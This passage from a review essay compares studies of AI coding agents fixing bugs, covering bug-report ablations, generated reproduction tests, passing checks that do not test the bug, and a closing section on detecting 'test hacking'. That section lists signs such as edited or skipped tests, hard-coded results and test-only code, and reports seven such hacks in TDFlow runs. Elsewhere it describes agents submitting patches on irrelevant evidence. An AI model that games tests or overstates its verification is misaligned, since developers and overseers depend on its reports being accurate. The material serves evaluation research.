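Hints about the repair mattered more than reproduction steps. Removing the steps and the expected behaviour had no significant effect, but removing suggested fixes significantly reduced success, and removing the location as well reduced it considerably further. Most of the value of the suggestions came from complete solutions. Removing one of these reduced success by 11%, while removing a partial suggestion made no difference.

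Bruno and colleagues explain that agents can manage without the steps and the expected behaviour as long as other useful cues remain. The last two rows of the table suggest that agents lose little without them even when the location and the suggested fixes are already gone. Removing the steps and the expected behaviour as well lowered the odds ratio only from 0.42 to 0.38. The agents still had a summary of the bug and a description of what went wrong, which for these 65 reports seem to have been nearly as useful alone as with the steps and the expected behaviour.

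The ablation by Khatib and colleagues gave a very different result for expected behaviour. They tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 31B, on 283 bug fixes from SWE-bench Pro. According to the blog post *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*, removing the requirements lowered the success rate by 64.6 percentage points for Qwen and 55.4 for Gemma, while removing references to files lowered it by 39.5 and 28.6 points. The post gives a 100% success rate with the full report, so the baseline apparently consists of tasks that each model had solved at least once. The models might have failed some of these on a second attempt even with nothing removed, which would exaggerate all of the drops.

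Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the two benchmarks. In an ordinary bug report, the expected behaviour may be little more than "it should not crash", which an agent can infer from the description of the crash. Pro's requirement lists are meant to remove ambiguity, so they can contain a lot of information that the rest of the report does not.

Khatib and colleagues also found that removing the section headings, without deleting any other content, lowered Qwen's score by 30.4 points and Gemma's by 9.6. The prose summaries of Li and colleagues may therefore help an agent partly because they are short and orderly, which makes them easier to use than the original issue even where the content is the same. The effect of layout may well be smaller for stronger models, as it was for Gemma.

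### Why steps, scripts and tests have different effects

"Reproduction" refers to different things in these studies, which may explain why reproduction steps matter so little in the bug reports when reproduction tests mattered so much to Li and colleagues' agents. For the year 0 bug, a user could write "call `days_in_february` with 0", or attach a script that makes the call and prints 29. Neither includes the requirement that the function raise a `ValueError`.

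| What the agent receives | How to trigger the bug | Something to run | The correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in prose | yes | no | only if the user adds it |
| Script that shows the failure | yes | yes | only if the user adds it |
| Reproduction test | yes | yes | yes |
| Prose summary of the test | usually | no | yes |

An agent can often turn prose steps into a script, or work out how to trigger the bug from a description of the failure, which would explain why the steps add little. A ready-made script saves the agent that work and gives it a reliable way to check whether the failure is still there. Scripts had an odds ratio of 2.52, while steps in prose had little or no benefit, which is some evidence that the feedback from running a script also helps.

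Bruno and colleagues gave all reproduction steps the same label, whether they were a script or a sentence. Their ablation also removed the steps together with the expected behaviour, and compared the result with reports that often contained the developers' solution. Li and colleagues never gave agents a suggested fix in words. So Bruno and colleagues' finding that a solution helps more than steps does not conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that a test helps more than a location or a stack trace.

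The correct result is also the hardest part for an agent to work out on its own. The agent can run the old code to learn that `days_in_february(0)` returns 29, but that won't show whether the developers want an error, a zero or nothing.

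## Reproduction tests written by models

The large gains in the last two sections came from the developers' tests, which an agent working from a new bug report doesn't have. The agent can write a test and confirm that it fails on the current code, but it can't check that the test passes on repaired code, because the repair doesn't exist yet. So it may not notice if the test fails for a reason unrelated to the bug.

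### How test generators work

Test generators are programs that use a language model to write a reproduction test from an issue and a codebase. Two of them, AssertFlip and e-Otter++, handle misleading failures in different ways.

AssertFlip, from Khatib and colleagues, starts with a test that passes. For the bug that gives February 1900 29 days, the model would first write a test that checks for the wrong answer:

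```python
assert days_in_february(1900) == 29
```

If the test crashes, the model reads the error message and revises the test until it passes on the buggy code. This rules out bad imports, missing set-up and most other faults in the test itself. Once the test passes, the model changes the 29 to 28. In response to a separate prompt, the model then checks whether the resulting failure matches the issue. If it decides the failure doesn't match, the generator discards the plan and starts again, up to ten times.

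With GPT-4o, AssertFlip wrote fail-to-pass tests for 189 of the 433 tasks (43.6%) in SWT-bench Verified, a test-writing benchmark derived from SWE-bench Verified. The rate fell to 24.2% when Khatib and colleagues asked the model for a failing test directly and kept the rest of the process the same. AssertFlip submitted no test for 107 tasks, and 58% of the tests it submitted were fail-to-pass.

Flipping the check deals with broken tests, but the model still has to guess the right answer when the issue doesn't specify it, as with year 0.

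The other generator, e-Otter++, comes from Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*. It writes ten tests and picks one:

1. The model writes each test from a different prompt. Some prompts leave out part of the surrounding code, and others contain a rewritten issue, such as a simplified one or one without the user's code snippets.
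2. The generator runs each test on the old code. The model reads the error and judges whether the test fails for the reason given in the issue. If not, it looks up more of the code and rewrites the test.
3. The generator runs all ten tests on five candidate fixes from another program. It prefers tests that fail on the old code and pass on at least one candidate.

Many of the candidate fixes are wrong, but they are still useful in place of the missing developer fix. Using them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the fail-to-pass rate from 47.4% to 63.0% on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On 267 issues from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, e-Otter++'s rate was only 42.7%. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that memorised tasks inflate the 63.0% figure. They add that the newer issues come from less popular projects, where reports may be less well written.

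Small open models do much worse. Soni, Ghosh and colleagues (*SWE-Tester*, 2026) trained five of them to write reproduction tests, and the best reached 14.1% on SWT-bench Verified. They also cite an earlier finding that a model's ability to fix a bug does not correlate with its ability to reproduce it.

### When a stronger model writes the test

Li and colleagues tested whether the tests help fix the bug, which a fail-to-pass rate doesn't show, by splitting the work between two models. A stronger model had 50 steps to produce one of the five signals from the issue and the code, and a weaker model then had 70 steps to repair the bug with that signal. The total matches the 120 steps given to an agent working alone. GPT-5 wrote the tests for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them for GPT-5 on the other sets. The stronger model did not see the hidden tests.

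The table gives the gain over the weaker model working alone, in percentage points, on 100 tasks from each set:

| Signal from the stronger model | Verified | Live | Pro (Python) | Pro (Go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Edit location | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| API usage | 8 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Execution context | 14 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Reproduction test | 26 | 24 | 28 | 19 |

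The reproduction test ranked first on every set, usually by a wide margin. These gains are smaller than the 44 points from the developers' own tests on bug fixes, but still large for tests written from the issue alone.

When the weaker model did both jobs, no signal added more than 4 points, so a separate test-writing stage achieves little by itself. Most of the gain seems to come from the stronger model's better understanding of the issue, which reaches the weaker model through the test.

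That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the weaker model with a generated test also beat the stronger model working alone. Li and colleagues found this surprising. Perhaps a model reads an issue more carefully when writing a test is its only job. A run with the stronger model in both stages would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

The tests were also far from complete. GPT-5 compared them with the benchmark's own tests, and the researchers checked its labels by hand:

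| Quality of the generated test | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully reproduced the issue | 20.5% |
| Missed some cases | 55.5% |
| Did not reproduce the issue | 12.5% |
| The agent could not work out how to run the project | 11.5% |

The 20.5% measures something stricter than the 63.0% for e-Otter++, so the two are not comparable. A test that checks only February 1900 is a fail-to-pass test, but it misses 2100. Some of the missed cases were probably impossible to infer from the issue, since the hidden tests often check behaviour that it doesn't mention.

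An incomplete test can evidently still be very useful to a weaker model. One correct case shows which function misbehaves and what the result should be, and a capable enough model can often work out the general rule from there. The risk is that the model stops once that case passes.

### When the repairing model is already strong

*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the missing experiment, with one strong model, GPT-5.4, both writing the tests and fixing the bugs. The experiment used 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent that normally writes its own reproduction test before it edits the code. Three variants replaced that step with a test from one of the generators e-Otter++, AssertFlip and Issue2Test.

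The plain agent solved 74 bugs, and none of the variants did better. The table also splits the bugs by the kind of test that each generator produced, with the plain agent's result on the same bugs in brackets:

| Source of the test | All 100 bugs | Bugs with a fail-to-pass test | Bugs with a fail-to-fail test |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-Otter++ | 71 (74) | 34 of 50 (35) | 37 of 50 (39) |
| Issue2Test | 71 (74) | 33 of 42 (33) | 38 of 58 (41) |
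| AssertFlip | 73 (74) | 56 of 70 (54) | 17 of 30 (20) |

Guo and colleagues conclude that fail-to-fail tests mislead agents and that even fail-to-pass tests help very little. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. With fail-to-fail tests, the agents solved two or three fewer bugs, which may be noise. In a later experiment, the researchers ran mini-SWE-agent with a smaller model five times on 50 harder bugs. It solved 58% of them at least once but only 24% every time, so its results varied between runs for about a third of the bugs.

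The agent also usually fixed the bug when it was given a wrong test. With fail-to-fail tests from e-Otter++, it still solved 37 of 50 bugs. Presumably it often identified the test as wrong, or fixed the bug despite it.

The results suggest that specialised generators brought no large benefit to an agent that was already writing its own tests. The study doesn't show that an agent would do as well without a test, because every version had a test.

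### A correct test that led to a partial patch

To find out why fail-to-pass tests helped so little, Guo and colleagues read the cases where the plain agent succeeded and a variant failed. They describe a recurring pattern in which the test covered one part of the issue and the agent fixed only that part. They don't say how often this happened, and the table implies there were few such cases unless the variant also fixed about as many bugs that the plain agent didn't.

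Their example is django-13512, a bug in the admin site that Django generates for managing a project's data. The site can display values in JSON, a common text format for structured data, but it showed Chinese characters in those values as codes such as `\u4e2d`. This happened because the site called Python's `json.dumps`, which by default replaces every character outside the basic English set with a code.

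Django made this call in two places. One call prepared the value for an editable form, and the other prepared it for a read-only page. The developers turned the replacement off by adding `ensure_ascii=False` to both calls.

The test from e-Otter++ put "中国" (China) into the editable form and checked that the form showed the characters instead of the codes. This is a valid fail-to-pass test. The agent changed the call for the form, saw the test pass, and submitted. The read-only page still showed the codes, so the patch failed the benchmark.

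This is a partial patch, and nothing about it suggests circumvention. The agent made the same correction as the developers, but in only one of the two places. It may not have ignored a clear instruction, either. The issue concerns the whole admin site, but Guo and colleagues' summary of it mentions only the form. To find the second place, an agent would have had to search for other calls to `json.dumps`, and it had little reason to once a test passed.

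### Several tests and a debugger

SWE-Doctor, the system that Guo and colleagues built in response, changes both how the agent writes tests and what it does with them.

First, a model lists the separate behaviours that the issue asks for and writes a test for each. For the Django bug, one test could check for readable text in the form and another for readable text on the read-only page. The system keeps a test only if it reaches the relevant code before it fails.

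Next, a model runs each test in a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its values. The model works backwards from the failure to the likely cause. It then writes a short diagnosis that names the suspected code, describes how the error spread, and suggests a direction for the fix. The system rejects any diagnosis the model writes without inspecting the running program.

Finally, mini-SWE-agent receives the diagnoses and the list of behaviours, then writes the patch. It no longer aims to make a particular test pass. Before it submits, it is prompted to check that it has dealt with every item on the list.

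The debugger can make even a fail-to-fail test useful. Suppose a model guesses that `days_in_february(0)` should return 0, when the developers want an error. Its test fails before and after their fix, and an agent that tries to make it pass will write the wrong patch. But a model that steps through the same test in a debugger will still correctly see that the function applies the leap-year rule to year 0 without checking the year first.

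Guo and colleagues compared SWE-Doctor with mini-SWE-agent and with live-SWE-agent, which writes extra tools for itself as it works. They used five models, and SWE-Doctor had the highest score with each of them on both benchmarks. These are the averages:

| Agent | 436 bugs from Verified | 107 Python bugs from Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 73.7% | 50.5% |
| live-SWE-agent | 71.8% | 51.4% |
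| SWE-Doctor | 75.7% | 59.4% |

The gain on Verified is small, and SWE-Doctor cost almost twice as much per bug there ($0.43 against $0.23 for mini-SWE-agent). On Pro, it gained 8.9 points over mini-SWE-agent and cost about a quarter more. The simpler agents did not get the extra budget, so some of the gain may come from more computation. SWE-Doctor kept its advantage in repeated runs, averaging 54.0% over five runs on 50 Pro bugs, against 45.2% for the better of the two simpler agents.

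On Pro, SWE-Doctor gained about as much over mini-SWE-agent on bugs with fail-to-fail tests (9.2 points) as on bugs with fail-to-pass tests (8.3 points). This is consistent with the agent benefiting from watching the test run, whether or not the test's expected result is right.

An ablation on 50 Pro bugs with GPT-5.4-mini tried to separate the two ideas:

| Version | Bugs solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-Doctor | 56% |
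| One test from e-Otter++ or Issue2Test instead of several | 48% each |
| One test from AssertFlip instead of several | 46% |
| Several tests, no debugger diagnosis | 48% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44% |

Removing either part lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, or four to five bugs. Guo and colleagues argue that writing several tests helps where the tests are fail-to-pass, based on a rise from 53.3% to 60.0%, and that the diagnosis helps where they are fail-to-fail, based on a rise from 40.6% to 53.1%. These percentages fit groups of 15 and 32 bugs, so the differences are one bug and four bugs. It is plausible that the two parts help in different cases, but a difference of one bug is hardly evidence for it.

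### Why generated tests helped in one study and not in the other

Who wrote the tests explains most of the difference between a gain of 19 to 28 points in one study and none in the other. Li and colleagues found large gains when the model writing the tests was stronger than the one repairing the bugs, but gains of at most 4 points when one model did both. Guo and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for both jobs and found losses of one to three bugs in 100, which is close to Li and colleagues' result for a single model. If a model misunderstands an issue, it will probably make the same mistake in its test and its patch.

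The strength of the repairing model matters too. GPT-5.4 solved 74 of the 100 bugs without a generator, so it had far less room to improve than GPT-4o. A generator probably couldn't have helped with some of the remaining 26, because a test written from the issue can't reveal the unstated requirements that some of Verified's hidden tests check.

Guo and colleagues put more weight on how the agent uses the test. They think an agent learns something about the bug if it treats the test as evidence, but stops once the test passes if it treats passing as the goal. The Django case and the results of SWE-Doctor both support this. But it can't fully explain why the studies differ, because the weaker models in the two-stage experiment gained a great deal even though they, too, were apparently told to pass the tests they received. Trying to pass a test seems worthwhile when the test's author understood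 the issue better than the agent fixing it.

The number of test cases may also have mattered. Li and colleagues told the stronger model to write several cases and cover every corner case, while the generators in the other study supplied one test per bug.

### Writing the test and the fix together

Google's programmers usually submit a fix and its test as one change, and those who review AI-written fixes asked for the same. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) studied whether one agent could write both without doing either job worse. They ran an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro on 120 bugs that people had reported inside Google, in six programming languages, with 20 runs per bug and at most 25 steps per run.

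The agent worked under five sets of instructions: write only a fix, write only a test, write a test and then a fix, write a fix and then a test, or write both in any order. A fix counted as successful if it passed the developers' own test, which the agent hadn't seen.

Agents that wrote both a fix and a test fixed about as many bugs as agents that wrote only a fix, and produced fail-to-pass tests for about as many as agents that wrote only a test. The agent that could choose which to write first solved eight bugs that the fix-only agent never solved, and missed four that the fix-only agent did solve. Nearly all of these bugs were solved only once in 20 attempts, so Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to chance.

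The order made almost no difference to the fixes. About 17% of patches succeeded when the agent wrote the test first, and 18% when it wrote the fix first or chose for itself. When it could choose, it usually started with the fix. These agents did not benefit from writing the test first, which many programmers recommend because it makes them think about the problem before they touch the code. This agrees with the small gains that Li and colleagues found when one model wrote both the test and the fix.

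The tests were more useful afterwards, for choosing between patches. These figures come from the runs in which the agent chose its own order:

| Patches considered | Share with a successful fix |
|---|---|
| All patches | 18% |
| Patches whose test fails on the old code and passes on the agent's fix | 44% |
| Patches whose test fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix | 77% |

Only the first two rows are useful in practice, since nobody has the developers' fix while the bug is still open. A team that picks from the second group still more than doubles its chance of a good patch. Ahmed and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they used their generated tests to screen patches from leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. For the top-ranked agent, the share of correct patches rose from 74.2% to 78.8%, but the screening threw out about 27% of the correct ones.

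The gap between 44% and 77% shows how much depends on the quality of the test. In finished runs where the agent's test failed on the old code and passed on its own fix, the test also passed on the developers' fix only 45% of the time. This rose to 53% when the agent wrote the test first. Cheng and colleagues found that in some failed runs, the agent had fitted the fix to a faulty test, or the test to a faulty fix, and stopped looking because the two agreed.

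## What an agent's own passing checks show about the bug

A check that an agent runs on its own patch can also pass without having anything to do with the bug. Suppose an agent has just changed the leap-year condition in `days_in_february` and runs this:

```python
assert days_in_february(2023) == 28
```

The check on 2023 passes, but it would have passed on the old code too because 2023 isn't divisible by four, so the agent has learned nothing about how the new code handles century years. Xu and Wu measured how often this happens.

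### Replaying each check on three versions of the code

Xu and Wu recorded every command an agent ran after its first edit to the project's own code. They kept the commands that checked something: runs of the project's tests, scripts that end in pass or fail, and scripts that print output for the agent to read. For each one, they saved the state of the code at that moment.

They then separated the agent's test files from its changes to the project, so they could run the agent's test without the agent's fix. A program added the test files to three clean copies of the project and ran the same command on each. One copy had the original buggy code, one had the agent's patch as it stood at the time, and one had the developer's fix.

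The study collected 3,730 checks. Of these, 797 had not passed when the agent ran them, and 15 gave a different result when repeated on the same code. Another 370 could not be compared across versions, for instance because the test imported a function that the agent had just written. That left 2,548 passing checks, which fall into four roles:

| Role | On the buggy code | On the developer fix | Checks | Leap-year example |
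|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-aligned bug-discriminating | fail | pass | 1,007 (39.5%) | 1900 has 28 days |
| Candidate-specific | fail | fail | 370 (14.5%) | 2000 has 28 days |
| Regression-only | pass | pass | 1,141 (44.8%) | 2023 has 28 days |
| Misleading | pass | fail | 30 (1.2%) | 2100 has 29 days |

All of these checks pass on the agent's own patch, so the second and fourth examples require a faulty patch. An agent that wrongly assumes no century year is a leap year writes a patch that returns 28 days for February 2000 and a check that expects 28. An agent that special-cased 1900 may check that February 2100 still has 29 days. That check passes on both its patch and the buggy code, but the correct answer is 28.

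A candidate-specific check doesn't always mean the patch is wrong. For the year 0 bug, an agent might raise an error with the message "invalid year" and test for those words. The developers' fix uses the message "no year zero" and would fail that test, although both fixes are reasonable.

### How many checks could have detected the bug

The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and worked on 110 tasks, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, a collection of issues that users filed after the model's training data ended. Xu and Wu ran each task twice under each of three conditions, and 643 of the 660 runs finished. In two conditions, the agent received messages, described below, about its checks. The counts of checks cover all three conditions.

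Of the comparable passing checks, 46.0% were regression-only or misleading, so they gave no evidence that the bug was gone. Regression-only checks are still worth running, but an agent may mistake one for proof that the fix worked.

Without any messages, 72.9% of runs included at least one passing check that would have failed on the buggy code. In 23.8% of runs, however, the agent submitted a patch after passing only checks that would also have passed on the buggy code. Xu and Wu call this "evidence-inadequate closure". Such a patch may still be correct, but the agent had no good reason from its checks to think so.

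Of the 1,377 checks that separated the buggy code from the agent's patch, 26.9% would have rejected the developers' own fix. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse an agent's tests to judge other patches. The rate is still lower than the one Cheng and colleagues reported for an older model, where more than half of such tests failed on the developers' fix.

The roles are somewhat correlated with success. Xu and Wu built a statistical model to predict which runs would resolve their task. Given one successful and one unsuccessful run, it ranked the successful one higher 52% of the time with only background information, and 69% of the time with information about the checks added. Good checks may lead to good patches, or an agent that understands the bug may write both.

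The 23.8% may be slightly too high. If an agent's only relevant check used a function from its own patch, the study excluded that check and could still count the run as having no relevant evidence.

But even a check with the best role can pass on a bad patch, as the test for 1900 passes on the special-case patch. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a less obvious case in Django. Programs often hold output in memory for a moment, and a call to `flush` sends it on at once. In Django's command-line tools, this call had no effect.

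The open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B added an automatic flush after every write and left the explicit `flush` call broken. The developers' test writes some text, calls `flush`, writes again, and then checks whether any flush reached the underlying output, so the automatic flushes were enough to make it pass. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit call, the patch failed. The patch also crashed on output objects that can't be flushed, which had worked before. This was one issue and a small model, but the test had the same pattern of results that Xu and Wu treat as the strongest evidence.

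### Evidence from older and newer agents

In an earlier study, *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) found similar results for models from 2024. They followed five repair systems, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, through the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For two of the systems, they checked whether the scripts written to reproduce the bug triggered it, which they did on only 41% to 57% of tasks.

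Even that may be an overestimate, because Ceka and colleagues relied on signals in the systems' own logs, such as the message "Issue reproduced". A script that failed for an unrelated reason could have counted as a reproduction.

The study also counted patches that passed the system's own reproduction script but failed the benchmark. This happened on 4% to 5% of tasks for Agentless, which is a pipeline, and on 17% to 30% for SWE-agent. Agentless's rate is lower partly because fewer of its patches passed their scripts in the first place.

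Agents also had trouble choosing existing tests. One system, MASAI, ran regression tests on more than 85% of tasks, but it ran a file containing any of the benchmark's regression tests in only 4% of cases.

Current models still have this problem on larger tasks. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In each of the 73 tasks, the agent builds a feature in two to ten stages, each on top of its earlier work. The instructions give the required names and error messages, so the hidden tests should depend less on details the agent wasn't given than those in SWE-bench do.

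The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, compared with 45.2% of the stages where the last run had failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, these pass rates were 68.6% and 68.1%, so the result of its last test run barely predicted whether its code would pass the hidden tests.

Errors from earlier stages account for much of this. When the previous stage had failed the hidden tests and the agent's own final test passed, the current stage succeeded only 24.5% of the time. The agents seldom went back to test their earlier work. Even when their checks covered every listed requirement, 45% of stages failed, sometimes because the agent had misread a requirement and tested for the wrong result. These tasks are not bug repairs and are much bigger than most SWE-bench issues, so the percentages may not apply to bug repair.

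The agents also tended to explain away failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an existing problem. It had run the test on the starting code to confirm this in only 23 of those cases. Xu and Wu identified irrelevant passes the same way, by running tests on the old code, and an agent can do this without access to the developer fix.

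### Whether writing or running more tests helps

If many checks are irrelevant, asking for more might not help much. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 runs of mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with six models.

The models varied widely in how often they wrote test files, but this had little relation to how many bugs they fixed. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote at least one test file on 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote test files on 97.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most, 74.4%, and wrote test files on 83.6%.

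Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four models, asking two of them to write new test files and two not to:

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the model started or stopped writing test files as asked | Solved before, of 500 | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 |
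| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks in both conditions, but it gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others, which may be mostly chance. Both models that stopped writing tests did slightly worse, and for Kimi K2 Thinking the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of up to 6.4 points. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the tests make no difference. But Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens without them.

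The study counts only files with names like `test_dates.py`. It would miss an agent that ran the project's tests, checked its work with a one-line command, or wrote a script called `reproduce.py`. GPT-5.2 probably checked its patches more often than the 2.4% figure suggests.

The test files also contained many more print statements than assertions. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 statements that print a value and 5 that compare one with an expected result. A printed value can be useful, but the model has to check whether it is correct.

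This also makes the 46.0% figure harder to interpret. A script that only prints `days_in_february(1900)` finishes without an error on all three versions of the code, though the output differs. Xu and Wu don't say exactly when such a script counts as passing. If finishing without an error is enough, the agent may have learned more from some of their regression-only checks than the label implies.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, went further and stopped agents from running project code. They gave 200 SWE-bench tasks to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to Codex with GPT-5.2. In one condition, the agents were told not to run tests, and the projects' dependencies were missing. The average success rate was 68.5%, compared with 69.75% for agents that could run anything. The difference is not significant, though the samples are too small to rule out a loss of several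 points. In a stricter version that blocked commands for running code, Claude Code scored 63%, compared with 67% without restrictions.

Lin and colleagues also looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without the ability to run code. In the cases where the agent had run checks on its patch, at least one check had passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex. That criterion is easy to meet, because many passing checks have nothing to do with the bug.

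Agents did only slightly worse when they couldn't run code, which makes it less plausible that reproduction tests help by providing feedback. The developers' tests added 44 points in Li and colleagues' experiment, while running self-chosen checks added about one point here. The agents here were much stronger to begin with, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that feedback helps little unless the test has the right expected result.

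### Telling agents how their checks do on the buggy code

Xu and Wu tried to improve the checks rather than increase their number. In one condition, each time a new check passed, the system also ran it on the buggy code and told the agent the result. If the check passed there too, the system explained that it could not distinguish the buggy code from the patched code. If the check failed there, the system confirmed that it could, but warned that one check does not establish that a patch is correct.

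Any message might make an agent more careful, so a second group of runs received a reminder of similar length and tone that asked the agent to consider whether its check was sensitive to the reported behaviour. A third group received no message.

| | No message | Generic reminder | Result on the buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted with only irrelevant passing checks | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
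| Had at least one check that could detect the bug | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Resolved the task | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

The replay result reduced submissions with only irrelevant evidence by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The reminder alone reduced them by 3.2 points compared with no message, which could be chance. Before the experiment, Xu and Wu set 10 points as the smallest effect they would consider important. The interval includes 10 points but also much smaller effects, so the feedback probably works but may not matter much in practice.

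The repair rate hardly changed. The difference from the reminder was 0.5 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.7 to a gain of 4.7. Many of the patches may already have been correct, and the agent just found better evidence for them. In other cases, a better check may still have missed what the hidden tests required. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Two smaller replications on 20 of the tasks gave weaker results. In the first, the agent had to write a plan and go through a verification phase before submitting. Without messages, 8.3% of its runs ended with only irrelevant evidence, compared with 18.9% for the ordinary agent on the same tasks. That left little for feedback to improve, and feedback beat the reminder by an estimated 3.1 points, with an interval that includes zero.

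The second replication used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which submitted on irrelevant evidence in 40.5% of runs without messages. The generic reminder lowered this by 7.5 points, and adding the replay result had no detectable further effect. Because there were so few tasks, the interval for the replay result's added effect is wide, from a 16-point benefit to a 21-point harm. A reminder is also much easier to add to an agent than test replay, so it may be better to try first.

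An agent can run irrelevant checks without trying to cheat. For example, it might change the leap-year rule, see its checks for 2023 and 2024 pass, and submit. It has not edited a test or special-cased an input, and its patch may be correct. The experiment fits this explanation, since agents that learned a check was irrelevant became more likely to run a relevant one. An agent trying to hide a bad patch would have little reason to do that. But this is only indirect evidence about intent, because Xu and Wu classified the checks by their results, not by the agents' reasons for running them.

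## Reading patches by hand for cheating

Two research teams have looked for cheating by reading patches from agents that had the benchmark's own tests. Li and colleagues checked 50 patches and found no cheating. For *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025), engineers checked 800 runs of the team's repair system and found seven cases.

### Fifty patches from the oracle experiment

Li and colleagues checked whether reproduction tests had helped so much only because agents changed the code to satisfy the tests without solving the problem. For the April 2026 version of their paper, they sampled 50 patches from their four task sets (Verified, Live, and the Python and Go parts of Pro) and found no intentional circumvention. For the revised version, they also had GPT-5 label the remaining patches, and it flagged none.

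The paper describes this inspection in only a few sentences. It doesn't state the criteria, how many people read each patch, or how often they agreed. It also doesn't state how many patches GPT-5 labelled or how often its labels were wrong. GPT-5 had written many of the patches, so it was partly labelling its own work.

It is also unclear whether the sample included only patches that passed the hidden tests. If it didn't, about a third of the 50 patches probably failed those tests, and failed patches can't have inflated the success rate.

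### Eight hundred runs of TDFlow

TDFlow is a repair system built around tests. Han and colleagues imagine that programmers will write the tests and leave models to write code that passes them. The system works in rounds:

1. A model reads the issue, the failing tests and their error messages, looks through the project, and proposes a patch.
2. The system runs the tests. For each one that fails, another model steps through it in a debugger and reports why it failed.
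3. The first model receives these reports along with all the earlier patches, and writes a new patch for the original code.

This continues for up to ten rounds. If no patch passes every test, the system submits the patch that passes the most reproduction tests without breaking a regression test.

Han and colleagues first compared TDFlow with four other systems on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. All five used GPT-4.1 and had access to the developers' tests:

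| System | Tasks solved with the developers' tests |
|---|---|
| TDFlow | 88.8% |
| Agentless | 61.0% |
| SWE-agent | 49.0% |
| ExpeRepair | 48.6% |
| OpenHands | 47.8% |

Three of the four other systems failed about half the tasks even though they could run the tests used for grading. This supports the earlier finding that having a test doesn't guarantee an agent can pass it. It also suggests that how a system uses its tests matters a great deal.

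With GPT-5, TDFlow solved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks using the developers' tests and 68.0% using tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. On tasks where every test Claude wrote was a valid fail-to-pass test, TDFlow solved 93.3%. Han and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is writing good tests. That seems broadly right, although tasks where all of a model's tests are valid are probably easier to begin with.

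Three software engineers then read the patches and logs from the runs with the developers' tests, looking for what Han and colleagues call test hacking. Each engineer flagged a patch if it showed any of 13 signs, and a patch counted as a hack if at least two engineers flagged it. There were four hacks on Lite and three on Verified, all counted as failures in the success rates above.

The paper reports 800 runs, 300 on Lite and 500 on Verified. However, according to its appendices, TDFlow couldn't run 22 of the Lite tasks and 45 of the Verified ones, which leaves 733. The hacking rate is therefore 0.9% if all 800 are counted, or 1.0% if only the 733 are.

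### What counted as a hack

Eight of the 13 signs concern the tests or the conditions in which they run. They include edited tests, skipped tests, weaker assertions, altered test data, and changed settings or software versions. The other five concern the program itself:

- changes that make the test pass without addressing the cause of the bug
- code that runs only during tests
- behaviour altered to satisfy the test
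- hard-coded results
- constants that otherwise appear only in the tests

Some of these signs also fit honest patches. The paper describes altered behaviour as "Production logic intentionally altered to match the test's expectations", which is true of almost any correct fix. For the year 0 bug, the test requires an error message that contains "no year zero", so a correct patch has to reuse a constant from the test. The engineers must have used their judgement, but the paper doesn't describe the seven hacks or give the number of patches that only one engineer flagged.

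The two-out-of-three rule protects against a single reader's false alarm, but it can also miss real hacks. Suppose each engineer independently flags 40% of them. Then 78% of the hacks would get at least one flag, but only 35% would get two or more. It would have been useful to know how many patches only one engineer flagged.

TDFlow also gave its models few opportunities to cheat. The model that proposed patches could view and search the project's files but could not edit them or run commands. The system blocked patches that touched the test folders, and the models couldn't see files outside the project. The messages models received after using a tool also included reminders to solve the underlying issue.

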